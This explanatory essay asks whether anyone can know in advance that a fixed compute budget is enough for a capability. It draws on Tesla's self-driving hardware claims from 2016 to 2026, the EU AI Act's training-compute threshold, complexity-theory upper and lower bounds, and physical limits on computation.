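# Can anyone know in advance that a fixed compute budget is enough for a capability?

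## What it means to say that a compute budget is enough

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine performs or can perform. People who build, sell, forecast or regulate artificial intelligence often say that a certain amount of compute is enough, or too little, for something no machine has yet done. Such a claim is harder to check than an engineer's promise that a bridge will carry a certain truck. The engineer has formulas for bridges and can drive the truck across. What a computer can do depends on its program as much as on its hardware, and nobody has the program for a capability that does not exist yet.

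Two claims of this kind have had large practical consequences. On 19 October 2016 the carmaker Tesla (2016) published a post titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". The cars could not drive themselves at the time, but customers could pay in advance for the promised self-driving software. The other claim is in the European Union's AI Act. The law currently presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the model's provider then takes on extra duties (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

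Tesla's post is a sufficiency claim, meaning a claim that a stated compute budget is enough for a stated capability. The AI Act depends more on an insufficiency claim, that a stated budget is too small. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations makes sense only if models well below it are mostly too weak to need the same scrutiny.

### Totals, speeds and memory traffic

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine, just as miles measure the length of a trip and miles per hour the speed of a car. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰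 FLOP in a week. Makers of car computers usually quote TOPS, trillions of operations per second, which is also a measure of speed.

Training compute is the total used to adjust a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP is roughly what a thousand A100s would perform in a year at top speed. Inference compute is the far smaller amount the finished model uses each time it runs. A common rule of thumb for language models is two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word. A 500-word answer (about 700 pieces) from a model with ten billion parameters therefore takes about 14 trillion FLOP, which an A100 can perform in less than a twentieth of a second.

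In reality that answer takes several seconds because of memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can move each second between its memory and its processors. The model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for every piece the chip has to fetch all ten billion parameters, about 20 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 can move about two trillion bytes a second, so it can read the parameters a hundred times a second and needs seven seconds for 700 pieces. The processors are idle for nearly all of that time, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would be hardly any faster. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, blamed memory bandwidth in April 2026 when he said that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla put in its cars from 2019, could not drive them without supervision. He put its bandwidth at an eighth of its successor's, according to the earnings-call transcript in *Full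 Transcript* (Alvarez, 2026). A car computer's TOPS figure therefore isn't enough on its own to support a sufficiency claim.

Tesla's claim is about an inference budget. The company can use as much training compute as it likes in its data centres, as long as the finished program fits on the car's computer and responds in time. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, a correct answer that comes a second late is useless because the car has already travelled 30 metres.

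The AI Act concerns the total compute used in training, regardless of how long training takes, but that total depends on which computation is counted. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, includes all computation used to enhance a model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that changes made after the main run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those figures, two models with nearly the same official compute total could differ in ability as much as if one had been trained with ten times the compute of the other.

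### Three readings of "enough"

Someone who says that a computer is enough for a task may mean any of these:

1. Existence: some program would do the task on this hardware, whether or not anyone ever finds it.
2. Known methods: a competent team could build such a program with the methods of today.
3. Delivery: this developer will build it by a given date.

A good laptop from 2015 can run a small language model of the mid-2020s, which will write a passable essay on request at a few words a second. Someone who said in 2015 that the laptop had all the hardware needed for writing essays would have been right that a suitable program could exist. They would have been wrong if they meant that people already knew how to make one, since researchers published the transformer, the network design behind such models, only in 2017. Anyone who expected such a program by the end of that year would have waited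 for years.

If a developer delivers a program that has the capability within the budget, then such a program exists, but its existence doesn't imply that any developer will deliver it. These claims also need different evidence. Whether such a program exists is a question for mathematics and computer science, and whether known methods can produce it is a question for engineers. A claim that a developer will deliver it also depends on the developer's money, staff and candour, and often on a regulator.

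The difference became expensive for some of Tesla's customers. In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid the company $8,000 for two driver-assistance packages, $3,000 of it for Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to the court order in FindLaw's *In re: Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, he says that he had read on Tesla's website that the cars had the hardware for full self-driving. He had also read that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, and he assumed that the software would reach him in a year or two. He thought he was buying delivery. That May someone asked Musk about the coast-to-coast drive, and Musk answered that it was "Just software limited" and that every car built since the previous October would manage it. (He also said that it was still on for the end of the year, which was a delivery claim, and the drive did not take place.)

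On their own, the words "just software limited" mean only that some program, not yet written, would do the job on the existing hardware. Tesla's website had a similar reservation, that self-driving depended on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval". The continued absence of the software can never prove that the hardware was too small, so a seller can fall back on this claim indefinitely while the buyer still has to drive the car himself.

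Musk's original wording was also ambiguous. At a press conference in October 2016 he said that the cars had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", the top level of the industry's scale, at which a car needs no human driver anywhere. Hardware can be necessary for that without being sufficient. Most listeners would have heard "all the hardware necessary", which means sufficient, but Rita Lin, the judge in LoSavio's case, made her finding conditional on that meaning. She found that the complaint alleged enough falsity "if Tesla meant to convey that its hardware was sufficient" for high or full automation, according to Reuters' *Tesla must face vehicle owners' lawsuit over self-driving claims* (2024). The court later let California owners sue as a class. An appeals court threw out that order in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's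 Self-Driving Claims* (2026), and the suit is still pending.

### Specifying the capability

A seller can also keep the meaning of "enough" fixed and reduce the capability that the hardware must support. In October 2026 a court in Seoul rejected a suit by 88 Tesla owners who wanted refunds. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Court Rejects Tesla Owners' Lawsuit Seeking 'Full Self-Driving' Refunds* (2026), the court found that the FSD option did not promise driving without human intervention. On that view, the owners bought what Tesla now calls supervised FSD, in which an attentive driver stays responsible. That may need a much smaller computer than unsupervised FSD, which has no such driver. Because the court was interpreting a contract, it did not need to decide whether the hardware could ever support unsupervised driving.

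A usable claim therefore has to name the task, the range of conditions in which the machine must perform it, and the acceptable failure rate. "Level 5" driving, for example, covers both dry streets in Texas and a snowstorm in Norway, and a computer that is enough for the first might not be enough for the second. On the April 2026 call, Musk said that Tesla would release unsupervised FSD to customers one area at a time, and mentioned complex intersections, bad road markings and weather.

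Reliability is easier to overlook. In 2016 Musk promised that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch of the controls. In 2019 he wrote, "We could have gamed an LA/NY Autopilot journey last year". Even an honest trip would have proved little about reliability. Suppose that serious crashes happen at random, at a constant average rate. A car that has one every 10,000 miles will complete the trip of about 2,800 miles without a crash with probability e^(−0.28), or about 76%. A car that is a hundred times safer, with one every million miles, will complete it 99.7% of the time. One successful trip hardly distinguishes the two cars, though over a million miles the worse one would crash about a hundred times.

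A tester needs about three million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one per million miles, because a car with exactly that rate would drive that far without crashing only about 5% of the time (e^(−3)). Tesla's subscription terms make its features conditional on reliability "far in excess of human drivers", with billions of miles of experience as the evidence. Driving that reliably is a different capability from completing one drive to Times Square, and it plausibly takes more compute, since a larger program has more room to handle the rare situations that a small one gets wrong.

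### Why success proves more than failure

Once the budget and the capability are precisely defined, the existence reading is simple: the budget is enough if at least one program that can run within it has the capability, and not enough if none does.

One working system proves that a compute budget is enough, provided that the system meets the stated conditions and reliability. It also proves this under the known-methods reading, since somebody now has a method. Failed attempts can't prove that a budget is too small, because each rules out only one program, or at best a family of similar ones, and a better program may exist. Nobody can try every program, since a memory of 8 gigabytes has 64 billion bits and therefore 2 to the power of 64 billion possible contents, a number with about 19 billion digits. Proving that a budget is too small takes an argument that covers all possible programs at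 once. The same holds for training budgets, with training methods and data in place of programs.

Failures are still evidence. If well-funded teams try for years with the best available methods and get nowhere, it becomes hard to believe that known methods are enough, and a missed deadline refutes a delivery claim outright. But it is often unclear what caused the failure. In the California case, the court took the absence of any long autonomous drive as evidence that the cars lacked the capability. The plaintiff's expert, though, emphasised that the sensors perform badly in harsh weather, and the court raised the lack of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the sensors are the obstacle, the cars would fail even with unlimited compute. Tesla's own remedy for Hardware 3 includes new cameras as well as new computers, both of which Quartz reports about 4 million cars would need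 to drive unsupervised.

Musk's statement about those cars was an insufficiency claim. Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability", he said, and added, "We did think at one point it would have that". His argument was about the kind of network Tesla now uses, the auto-regressive transformer, which produces its output piece by piece and so has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly. The argument supports the conclusion that Tesla's present methods will not fit on Hardware 3, but it does not rule out every other program. On the same call, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, announced a "distilled" version of the newest supervised software for Hardware 3, meaning a smaller program trained to imitate the larger one, with basically all of the same features. Judging the old computer by the size of the original program would therefore have underestimated what it could run.

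### Which claim sellers, forecasters and regulators rely on

Sellers rely on claims that a compute budget is enough, because the customer pays for the hardware now and gets the program later. When such a claim is wrong, the software fails to arrive, the seller asks for more time, and people lose confidence in the claim over years, without any single event refuting it.

Forecasters who derive a date for human-level AI from compute also start from a claim that some amount of compute is enough. They estimate how much such a system would need and then work out when somebody will be able to afford it. For the date to be meaningful, the right methods must be available by then, not merely exist in principle. These forecasters also claim that compute is insufficient when they rule out an early date because that year's hardware will be too weak.

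Regulators mostly rely on the assumption that compute below a threshold is not enough for a dangerous capability. The AI Act's presumption about models above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is weak, since a provider can contest it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, so a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, however, it may not be examined at all. Heim and Koessler concede that certain low-compute models could present significant risks, and that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute a given capability takes. A single small model with a dangerous ability would refute the assumption, and one could appear at any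 time. The Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and must amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

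## What can be proved before anyone has built the system

If a capability is defined as passing a finite test, with a fixed list of questions and a rule for marking the answers, then in principle someone can check mechanically whether a compute budget is enough. Suppose the budget allows programs of at most n bits that run for at most T steps. Someone can list every string of up to n bits, run each one as a program, stop it after T steps and mark its answers. The budget is enough if and only if at least one program passes.

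The cutoff at T steps is essential because some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for identifying them. With a cutoff, nobody needs to identify them, because any program that hasn't finished within T steps counts as a failure.

The question has a definite answer, but the search for it takes about 2^n times T steps, which is far too many even for tiny programs. A hundred bits is about the length of a twelve-letter word, and there are 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of at most that length. If each may run for a million steps, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, needs 80 billion years, nearly six times the age of the universe. Each further bit doubles the time.

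### Why a finite test is too easy

Even a completed search would not show that a budget is enough for a capability, because a program can pass any finite test by looking up stored answers. For a million multiple-choice questions with four options each, the table of answers takes up two million bits, or a quarter of a megabyte, and looking up an answer takes almost no computation. Any budget with room for that table is provably enough to pass the test, whatever the questions are about.

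A tester can rule out a lookup table of the answers by limiting the program to fewer bits than the table would take up. A program that still passes must exploit some regularity in the answers, but that regularity may come from the way the test was written rather than from the subject. For example, if the right option is always the longest one, a very short program that picks the longest option will get full marks.

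Buyers want a machine that can handle cases nobody has listed. Mathematicians can define correct sorting for infinitely many inputs in one line: the output must contain the same items as the input, with none smaller than the one before it. A definition of safe driving would need a probability distribution over every situation a car may meet and a rule for what counts as a mistake in each, and nobody has written down either. "Fewer than one serious crash per million miles" is precise enough for a road test, but a proof would also need a mathematical description of the roads and other drivers.

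Rice's theorem, a 1950s extension of Turing's result, shows that even for a finished program, no general procedure can determine from the program's text how it behaves on all possible inputs. People can still prove things about particular, well-designed programs. For neural networks, though, Fortnow and Gasarch (2025) conclude in *AI and Intro Theory*, a post on their blog about the theory of computation, that for the most part one can only observe inputs and outputs.

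### Upper and lower bounds

Complexity theory studies how many steps it takes to solve exactly defined problems. Giving an algorithm and counting its steps establishes an upper bound, which proves that this many steps are enough. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve the problem in fewer than a given number of steps. These bounds can prove that a compute budget is or isn't enough, if "enough" means only that a suitable program exists.

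For sorting by comparison, the two bounds are nearly equal. A list of n items can start in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to treat each of them differently. A comparison of two items has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small pieces and merges them, never needs more than 19 million.

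But the proof covers only programs that learn about the items by comparing them in pairs. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and write out the sorted list from the counts, without comparing any two marks. Many lower bounds likewise cover only certain kinds of program, and a better program may be of another kind.

Multiplication shows how wrong an unproved belief about necessary steps can be. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take n² small multiplications. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better. People had been multiplying for thousands of years without finding one, which looked like good evidence. Within about a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method. He split one number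 into halves a and b and the other into c and d. The school method then needs four products, ac, ad, bc and bd, but it uses ad and bc only as a sum, and that sum equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three products are enough. Repeating this on ever smaller pieces reduces the number of small multiplications from n² to about n^1.585. Two 1,024-digit numbers then take about 59,000 digit multiplications instead of a million.

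Later methods reduced the count to about n log n, and in October 2026 OpenAI beat that (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*). Even with others' improvements to OpenAI's result, and ignoring overheads, the latest gain is less than 0.02% on numbers with a billion digits.

### What fell in 2026, and how far

Several more beliefs about how many steps a problem requires were disproved that same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and after decades of slight improvements most specialists believed that nobody could lower the exponent. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) explain and extend it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Researchers had already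 proved that n² steps are necessary for programs that can only test whether simple combinations of up to three of the numbers are positive, negative or zero. That proof doesn't cover the new algorithm, which scrambles the numbers and turns the problem into counting triangles in a network.

This doesn't change any practical compute budget. Ignoring overheads, n^1.9992 is half of n² only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

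The exponential time hypothesis mattered more to theorists. It held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, grows as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) wrote that computer scientists would probably not disprove a stronger version soon. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted both versions ten years later with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

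Hundreds of lower bounds for other problems depended on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is also unproven.

Experts erred in the other direction about matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in running a neural network. Many researchers expected that someone would eventually find a way to multiply two n × n matrices in close to n² steps. In October 2026 OpenAI reached n^2.25 steps, and in November it proved that programs restricted to the four arithmetic operations need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch wrote that it "never occurred to me" that anyone would prove such a lower bound.

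This lower bound applies to an operation that AI chips perform constantly, but we can conclude little from it about any particular chip. By this bound, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes at least 2.8 million multiplications. The school method uses a billion, so the bound excludes only budgets more than about 350 times smaller than that method needs. It also doesn't cover programs that manipulate the individual bits of the numbers, and a program that drives a car might not multiply matrices at all.

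### Why general lower bounds are so hard to prove

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed by counting that almost every function is hard to compute. There are 2^(2^100) functions that answer yes or no to every possible 100-bit input, and far fewer small circuits, so nearly all of these functions need more than 10²⁷ logic gates. But the counting doesn't show that any particular useful function is hard to compute.

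A proof that a particular function is hard to compute must rule out every efficient program, even one that takes an unlikely route, such as adding numbers by counting triangles. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain that this would mean showing that a neural network fails with every possible set of weights, and that every other efficient program fails too. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a further obstacle. Many hardness proofs identify a simple property that most functions have and easily computed functions lack. Such a property would also distinguish truly random functions from the imitations used in cryptography, so if the cryptography is secure, no proof of this kind can rule out all efficient programs.

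The best-known open question of this type is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Looking for a short program that passes a finite test is the same sort of problem, since each candidate runs quickly but there are 2^n of them. If P equalled NP, and an algorithm for NP problems were fast in practice, the 80-billion-year search would be unnecessary.

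P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. The nearest success so far, also described in the column, came in late November, when Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different. These are the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with addition and multiplication. Both proofs concern the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that resembles the determinant without its minus signs. Programs can compute the determinant in polynomial time, but the proofs show that no program using only addition and multiplication can do the same for the permanent.

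The proven minimum is still far below what the best known method needs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bound for an n × n matrix is 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, while the best known method takes about 2^n. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix would be about three million operations, or three per entry, while the best known method would take about 10³⁰¹. A budget between those figures might or might not be enough.

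The result also does not carry over to ordinary computers. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) note in *VP ≠ VNP* that programs limited to adding and multiplying could be much weaker than programs that work directly on bits. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that P and NP differ in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who is 96% confident that they do differ, thinks a proof might come at any time.

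Such a proof would not establish how much compute is enough for driving or any other task of fixed size. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but too slow to use. If P and NP differ, every program for the hardest problems in NP will be slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not come up in practice. Programs already solve many practical cases of 3-SAT well.

### Physical limits

Physics sets limits that apply to any program. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's A100 draws up to 400 watts, so at top speed it uses about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, that would be 450,000 times the minimum. On the same assumption, the 10²⁵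 FLOP of the EU's threshold could in principle take 8 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric car uses in 30 miles, but A100s at top speed would use 3.6 million kilowatt-hours. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computation is possible in principle without erasing anything, in which case Landauer's limit does not apply.

The speed of light limits how quickly one step can follow another when each depends on a signal from somewhere else. Practical machines are far from this limit too. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it could go from a processor to memory a few centimetres away and back in less than a nanosecond, but an A100 waits several hundred nanoseconds for data from its main memory.

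These limits apply to what a machine can do, but showing that a budget is too small also requires a figure for how much computation the task needs. For driving, the only minimum that is easy to defend is tiny. Eight cameras with a million pixels each, at 30 frames a second, deliver 240 million pixels a second. A program that uses every pixel needs at least that many operations for each second of video, and a computer rated at 100 TOPS (trillion operations per second) performs them in 2.4 microseconds.

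### Evidence in place of proof

An engineer may reply that nobody needs a proof. People send their card numbers over the internet although nobody has proved that the encryption is hard to break. They rely on an insufficiency claim, that attackers have too little computing power to break it, and the evidence for that claim is largely decades of failed attacks.

The beliefs about 3SUM and 3-SAT were false, but anyone who had planned a real project around them would have lost nothing. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the programs people already use. However, the method Karatsuba found in a week as a student cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a pair of thousand-digit numbers by a factor of 18.

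Under this reply, then, a claim about a budget may still turn out to be false, possibly by a large factor and without warning. Cryptographers plan for this by choosing longer keys than the known attacks require and replacing a method when the attacks improve. A carmaker that sells hardware on good evidence that it will be enough would likewise have to leave a margin, and say who pays for a new computer if the margin is too small.

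It also makes the quality of the evidence matter. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he held his beliefs. For P ≠ NP, he had a long record of failed attempts to find fast methods, but he was more convinced by the theorem that a fast method for one problem, SAT, would give fast methods for every problem in NP. For 3SUM, he had a record of failed attempts and a much smaller group of linked problems, and he wished for a theorem as strong as the one about SAT. His belief about 3SUM has since been overturned. A claim that some computer is too small for driving is supported by no such theorem, only by failed attempts over far fewer years than for 3SUM. When Tesla claimed in 2016 that its computer was big enough, it could not point to a working system even on a larger machine.

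## What carmakers promised about on-board computers, 2016 to 2026

Buyers who can get neither a proof nor a demonstration can still look at how similar claims turned out. Tesla has the longest record of making them. Since October 2016 it has built four versions of an on-board computer into its cars, each time telling customers that the hardware was enough for self-driving. It has since replaced or given up on three of them.

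| Computer | In new cars from | Speed | What ended the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 | October 2016 | More than 40 times its predecessor | Free replacement for FSD buyers from 2019 |
| Hardware 2.5 | Summer 2017 | 110 camera frames a second | The same replacement |
| Hardware 3 | Early 2019 | 144 TOPS, or 2,300 camera frames a second | Musk's admissions of January 2025 and April 2026 |
| Hardware 4 (AI4) | Early 2023 | Three to eight times Hardware 3 | Nothing yet, though customers' cars still need an attentive driver |

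### Hardware 2 and 2.5

In its October 2016 post, Tesla said its cars would have the hardware to drive themselves "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The hardware was eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a radar and a computer from the chip company Nvidia. Hull (2016), in *Tesla Says All Vehicles in Production Capable of Self-Driving*, reports that Tesla rated the computer at more than 40 times the computing power of the previous generation.

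The previous computer used a chip from the Israeli firm Mobileye and helped to keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one in front. To conclude that a computer 40 times faster would be enough for full self-driving, Tesla needed an estimate of how much more computation it takes to drive without a human. The announcement gave no such estimate, and the true figure could have been 10 times or 10,000 times as much.

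Musk repeated the website's caveat about validation and approval but told reporters that day that "the foundation is laid" (Ferris, 2016, *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*). He also ruled out refitting older cars, according to WNYC's *Tesla Has Begun Making All Its New Cars Self-Driving* (2016). Even someone whose Tesla had arrived a week earlier would have to buy another car to get the new hardware.

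Tesla changed the computer within a year. Hardware 2.5, which went into new cars in summer 2017, had an extra processor and some duplicate wiring. But Tesla said in August that it still expected Hardware 2 to drive more than twice as safely as the average human. It said it would give customers the 2.5 computer for free if that turned out to be wrong, though it thought this highly unlikely.

This early retrofit promise offered little protection, because Tesla itself said the two computers were nearly the same. The replacement would have helped only if Hardware 2 had fallen just short.

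That November, Musk told investors that the existing computer should manage roughly human-level safety. He said regulators might insist on more, in which case Tesla could easily replace the computer with a better one. Thirteen months earlier, the claim had been "substantially greater" than human safety. Musk now also attributed the possible need for a new computer to regulators.

The first real evidence about compute came in October 2018 from Andrej Karpathy, who then ran Tesla's AI team. He told investors that the team had trained large neural networks that worked very well, but couldn't put them in customers' cars because the cars' computers were too slow. He was claiming that the computers were insufficient for known methods. The engineers had evidence for this because they had both the networks and the computers, and could see that the networks didn't fit. This didn't show that the networks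 could drive a car unsupervised, and at the time they couldn't.

Tesla did not announce that Hardware 2 had failed. It announced a better computer.

### Hardware 3

On 29 March 2019, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Anyone who purchased full self-driving will get FSD computer upgrade for free". He added in the same tweet, which Teslarati reproduces, that the new computer needed no change to the sensors or the wiring, and called this very important. It was important because Tesla could keep the promise cheaply, with a technician replacing only one box.

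Tesla gave the details on 22 April 2019 at Autonomy Day, an event for investors. The new computer had two identical chips of Tesla's own design, each rated at 72 TOPS. It processed 2,300 camera frames a second when running Tesla's networks, 21 times as many as the 110 that Hardware 2.5 managed. The second chip was also meant to let the car keep driving if the first failed. A program that relied on both chips would lose that protection, so for a car without a human driver the safe budget was closer to 72 TOPS than to the advertised 144.

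Musk said that every car Tesla was then making had the hardware it needed for full self-driving, and that only the software had to improve. He expected more than a million such cars on the road within about a year, ready to work as robotaxis. He also said that a successor to the chip, about three times as good, was already half designed.

Tesla's wording in 2019 was almost the same as in 2016, but the computer was 21 times as fast. Self-driving would not have required the new computer if the first claim had been right, and if it was wrong, listeners had reason to ask what Tesla had learned since. By 2019 Tesla had two and a half years of data from its cars, and its networks had outgrown the old hardware. But it still had no system that could drive unsupervised on any computer, however large, so it had no measurement of how much computing power the finished program would need.

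Tesla kept its promise to replace the older computers for people who had bought FSD. But when it began selling FSD as a monthly subscription in July 2021, it asked owners of cars with the older computers to pay $1,500 for Hardware 3 before they could subscribe. Many of them pointed out that Tesla had sold them cars with "full self-driving hardware", and the company cut the price to $1,000.

### Hardware 4 and the retreat

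Hardware 4 reached customers in early 2023. Tesla published no TOPS figure for it, but autoevolution estimated that it was three to eight times as powerful as Hardware 3. The extra power made little difference for more than a year, because Tesla ran Hardware 3's software on it in emulation.

In January 2023 Musk told investors that Hardware 3 might end up two or three hundred per cent safer than a human driver, and the new computer, Hardware 4, five or six hundred per cent. He said that replacing Hardware 3 with Hardware 4 would cost too much to be worthwhile. By his account, cars with Hardware 3 would be less safe than those with Hardware 4 but would still drive themselves.

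The ratings allow a rough estimate of how far off the 2016 claim was. Hardware 4 is three to eight times as fast as Hardware 3, which is 21 times as fast as Hardware 2.5. Hardware 2 was no faster than 2.5, so if Hardware 4 turns out to be just enough, Hardware 2 was too slow by a factor of at least 60 and perhaps 170. This estimate assumes Tesla's present methods and considers only speed, and a more efficient program would reduce it. But doubling or tripling the computer's speed in 2016 as a safety margin would still have fallen far short.

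Tesla gave up the claim for Hardware 3 in stages. In October 2024, Musk said the company was not completely sure that Hardware 3 would be safe enough for unsupervised driving, and that it would upgrade FSD buyers for free if it was not. In January 2025, according to Quartz, he said Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for people who had bought FSD. He said this would be "painful and difficult, but we'll get it done", and that he was now rather glad that not many people had bought the package.

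In October 2025 Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, told investors that "we have not completely given up on HW3". His statement and Musk's from January can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a company can plan for a costly replacement and still hope to find a smaller program that makes it unnecessary. In its shareholder letter for that quarter, Tesla also changed its standard wording that all its cars had self-driving hardware, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD*.

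Musk ended the claim on 22 April 2026, when he said that Hardware 3 had too little memory bandwidth for unsupervised driving. FSD buyers would be able to trade in their car for a discount on one with AI4, or have the computer in their current car replaced. The replacement would be a much larger job than the simple swap of 2019. "And you also need to replace the cameras, unfortunately", Teslarati quotes Musk as saying. He said that service centres would be too slow for the work, so Tesla would have to set up "microfactories" in large cities. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* points out that he gave no date for the microfactories and no price for either option.

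By the July 2026 earnings call, owners of Hardware 3 cars were receiving FSD v14 Lite, a reduced version of Tesla's supervised software. Tesla had promised it in April for the end of June. When an analyst on the call asked whether Tesla still planned to upgrade the hardware, Musk said that upgrading would be "financially sensible at some point" and that he would rather fit a later board than Hardware 4. According to Electrek, the candidates he named were a moderately improved AI4, due in mid-2027, and the more powerful AI5, which would go into Tesla's humanoid robot first.

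Before each earnings call, Tesla's shareholders submit questions online and vote on them. In October 2026, the fifth-ranked question was when Tesla would give Hardware 3 owners a clear plan and tell them whether they could upgrade for free. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla read out nine questions, including some ranked lower, but not this one. No analyst raised it either.

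At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, an owner asked whether people who had bought FSD for a Hardware 3 car could transfer it to a new Hardware 4 car and get a discount on that car for their years of waiting. Musk said yes but gave no amount, starting date or conditions, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD*, 2026). Two days later, Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March (Hale, *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, 2026).

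Tesla had allowed transfers before for limited periods. At the 2024 annual meeting, Musk extended one of these periods after somebody in the audience shouted for "just one more quarter", Teslarati reported. He had also already offered a discount on trade-ins in April. Tesla did not announce that it would replace the computers in existing cars.

At the meeting, Musk also blamed a flaw in a part of the Hardware 3 chip that Tesla had licensed from another company, which he didn't name, and said that it was like a hardware defect. Until then Tesla had said that self-driving needed more compute than it had expected, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). If Tesla underestimated the task, its forecast was wrong, but if the chip never met its specification, the 2019 claim was about a computer that Tesla had designed but not built, and nobody knows whether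 that computer would have been enough. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the flaw.

### The retrofit promise as insurance

A promise to replace the computer if it proves too weak works like insurance. The buyer pays now for hardware that may not be enough, and the seller agrees to bear the cost if it isn't. With good insurance, the buyer hardly needs to care whether the seller correctly estimated how much computing power the car would need. The seller, who knows more about the computer, has a reason to estimate carefully or leave a margin.

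The cost of such a policy depends on how many cars it covers. Suppose, for illustration, that a new computer and cameras cost Tesla $2,000 per car, including labor, and that in 2019 the company thought there was a 30% chance of needing them. It should then have set aside $600 for each car covered. The thousands of dollars a buyer paid for FSD would have been more than enough to fund this. On a car sold without FSD, the $600 would have come out of the ordinary profit.

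Tesla's policy covers only the first group. About four million cars have Hardware 3, and an estimated 300,000 of their owners bought FSD, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), a German report on the December meeting. At $2,000 each, refitting the buyers' cars, 7.5% of the total, would cost $600 million, and refitting all four million would cost $8 billion. Refunding 300,000 packages at $8,000 to $15,000 each would cost between $2.4 billion and $4.5 billion. If the $2,000 figure is roughly right, refitting the buyers' cars would cost Tesla far less than refunding their owners.

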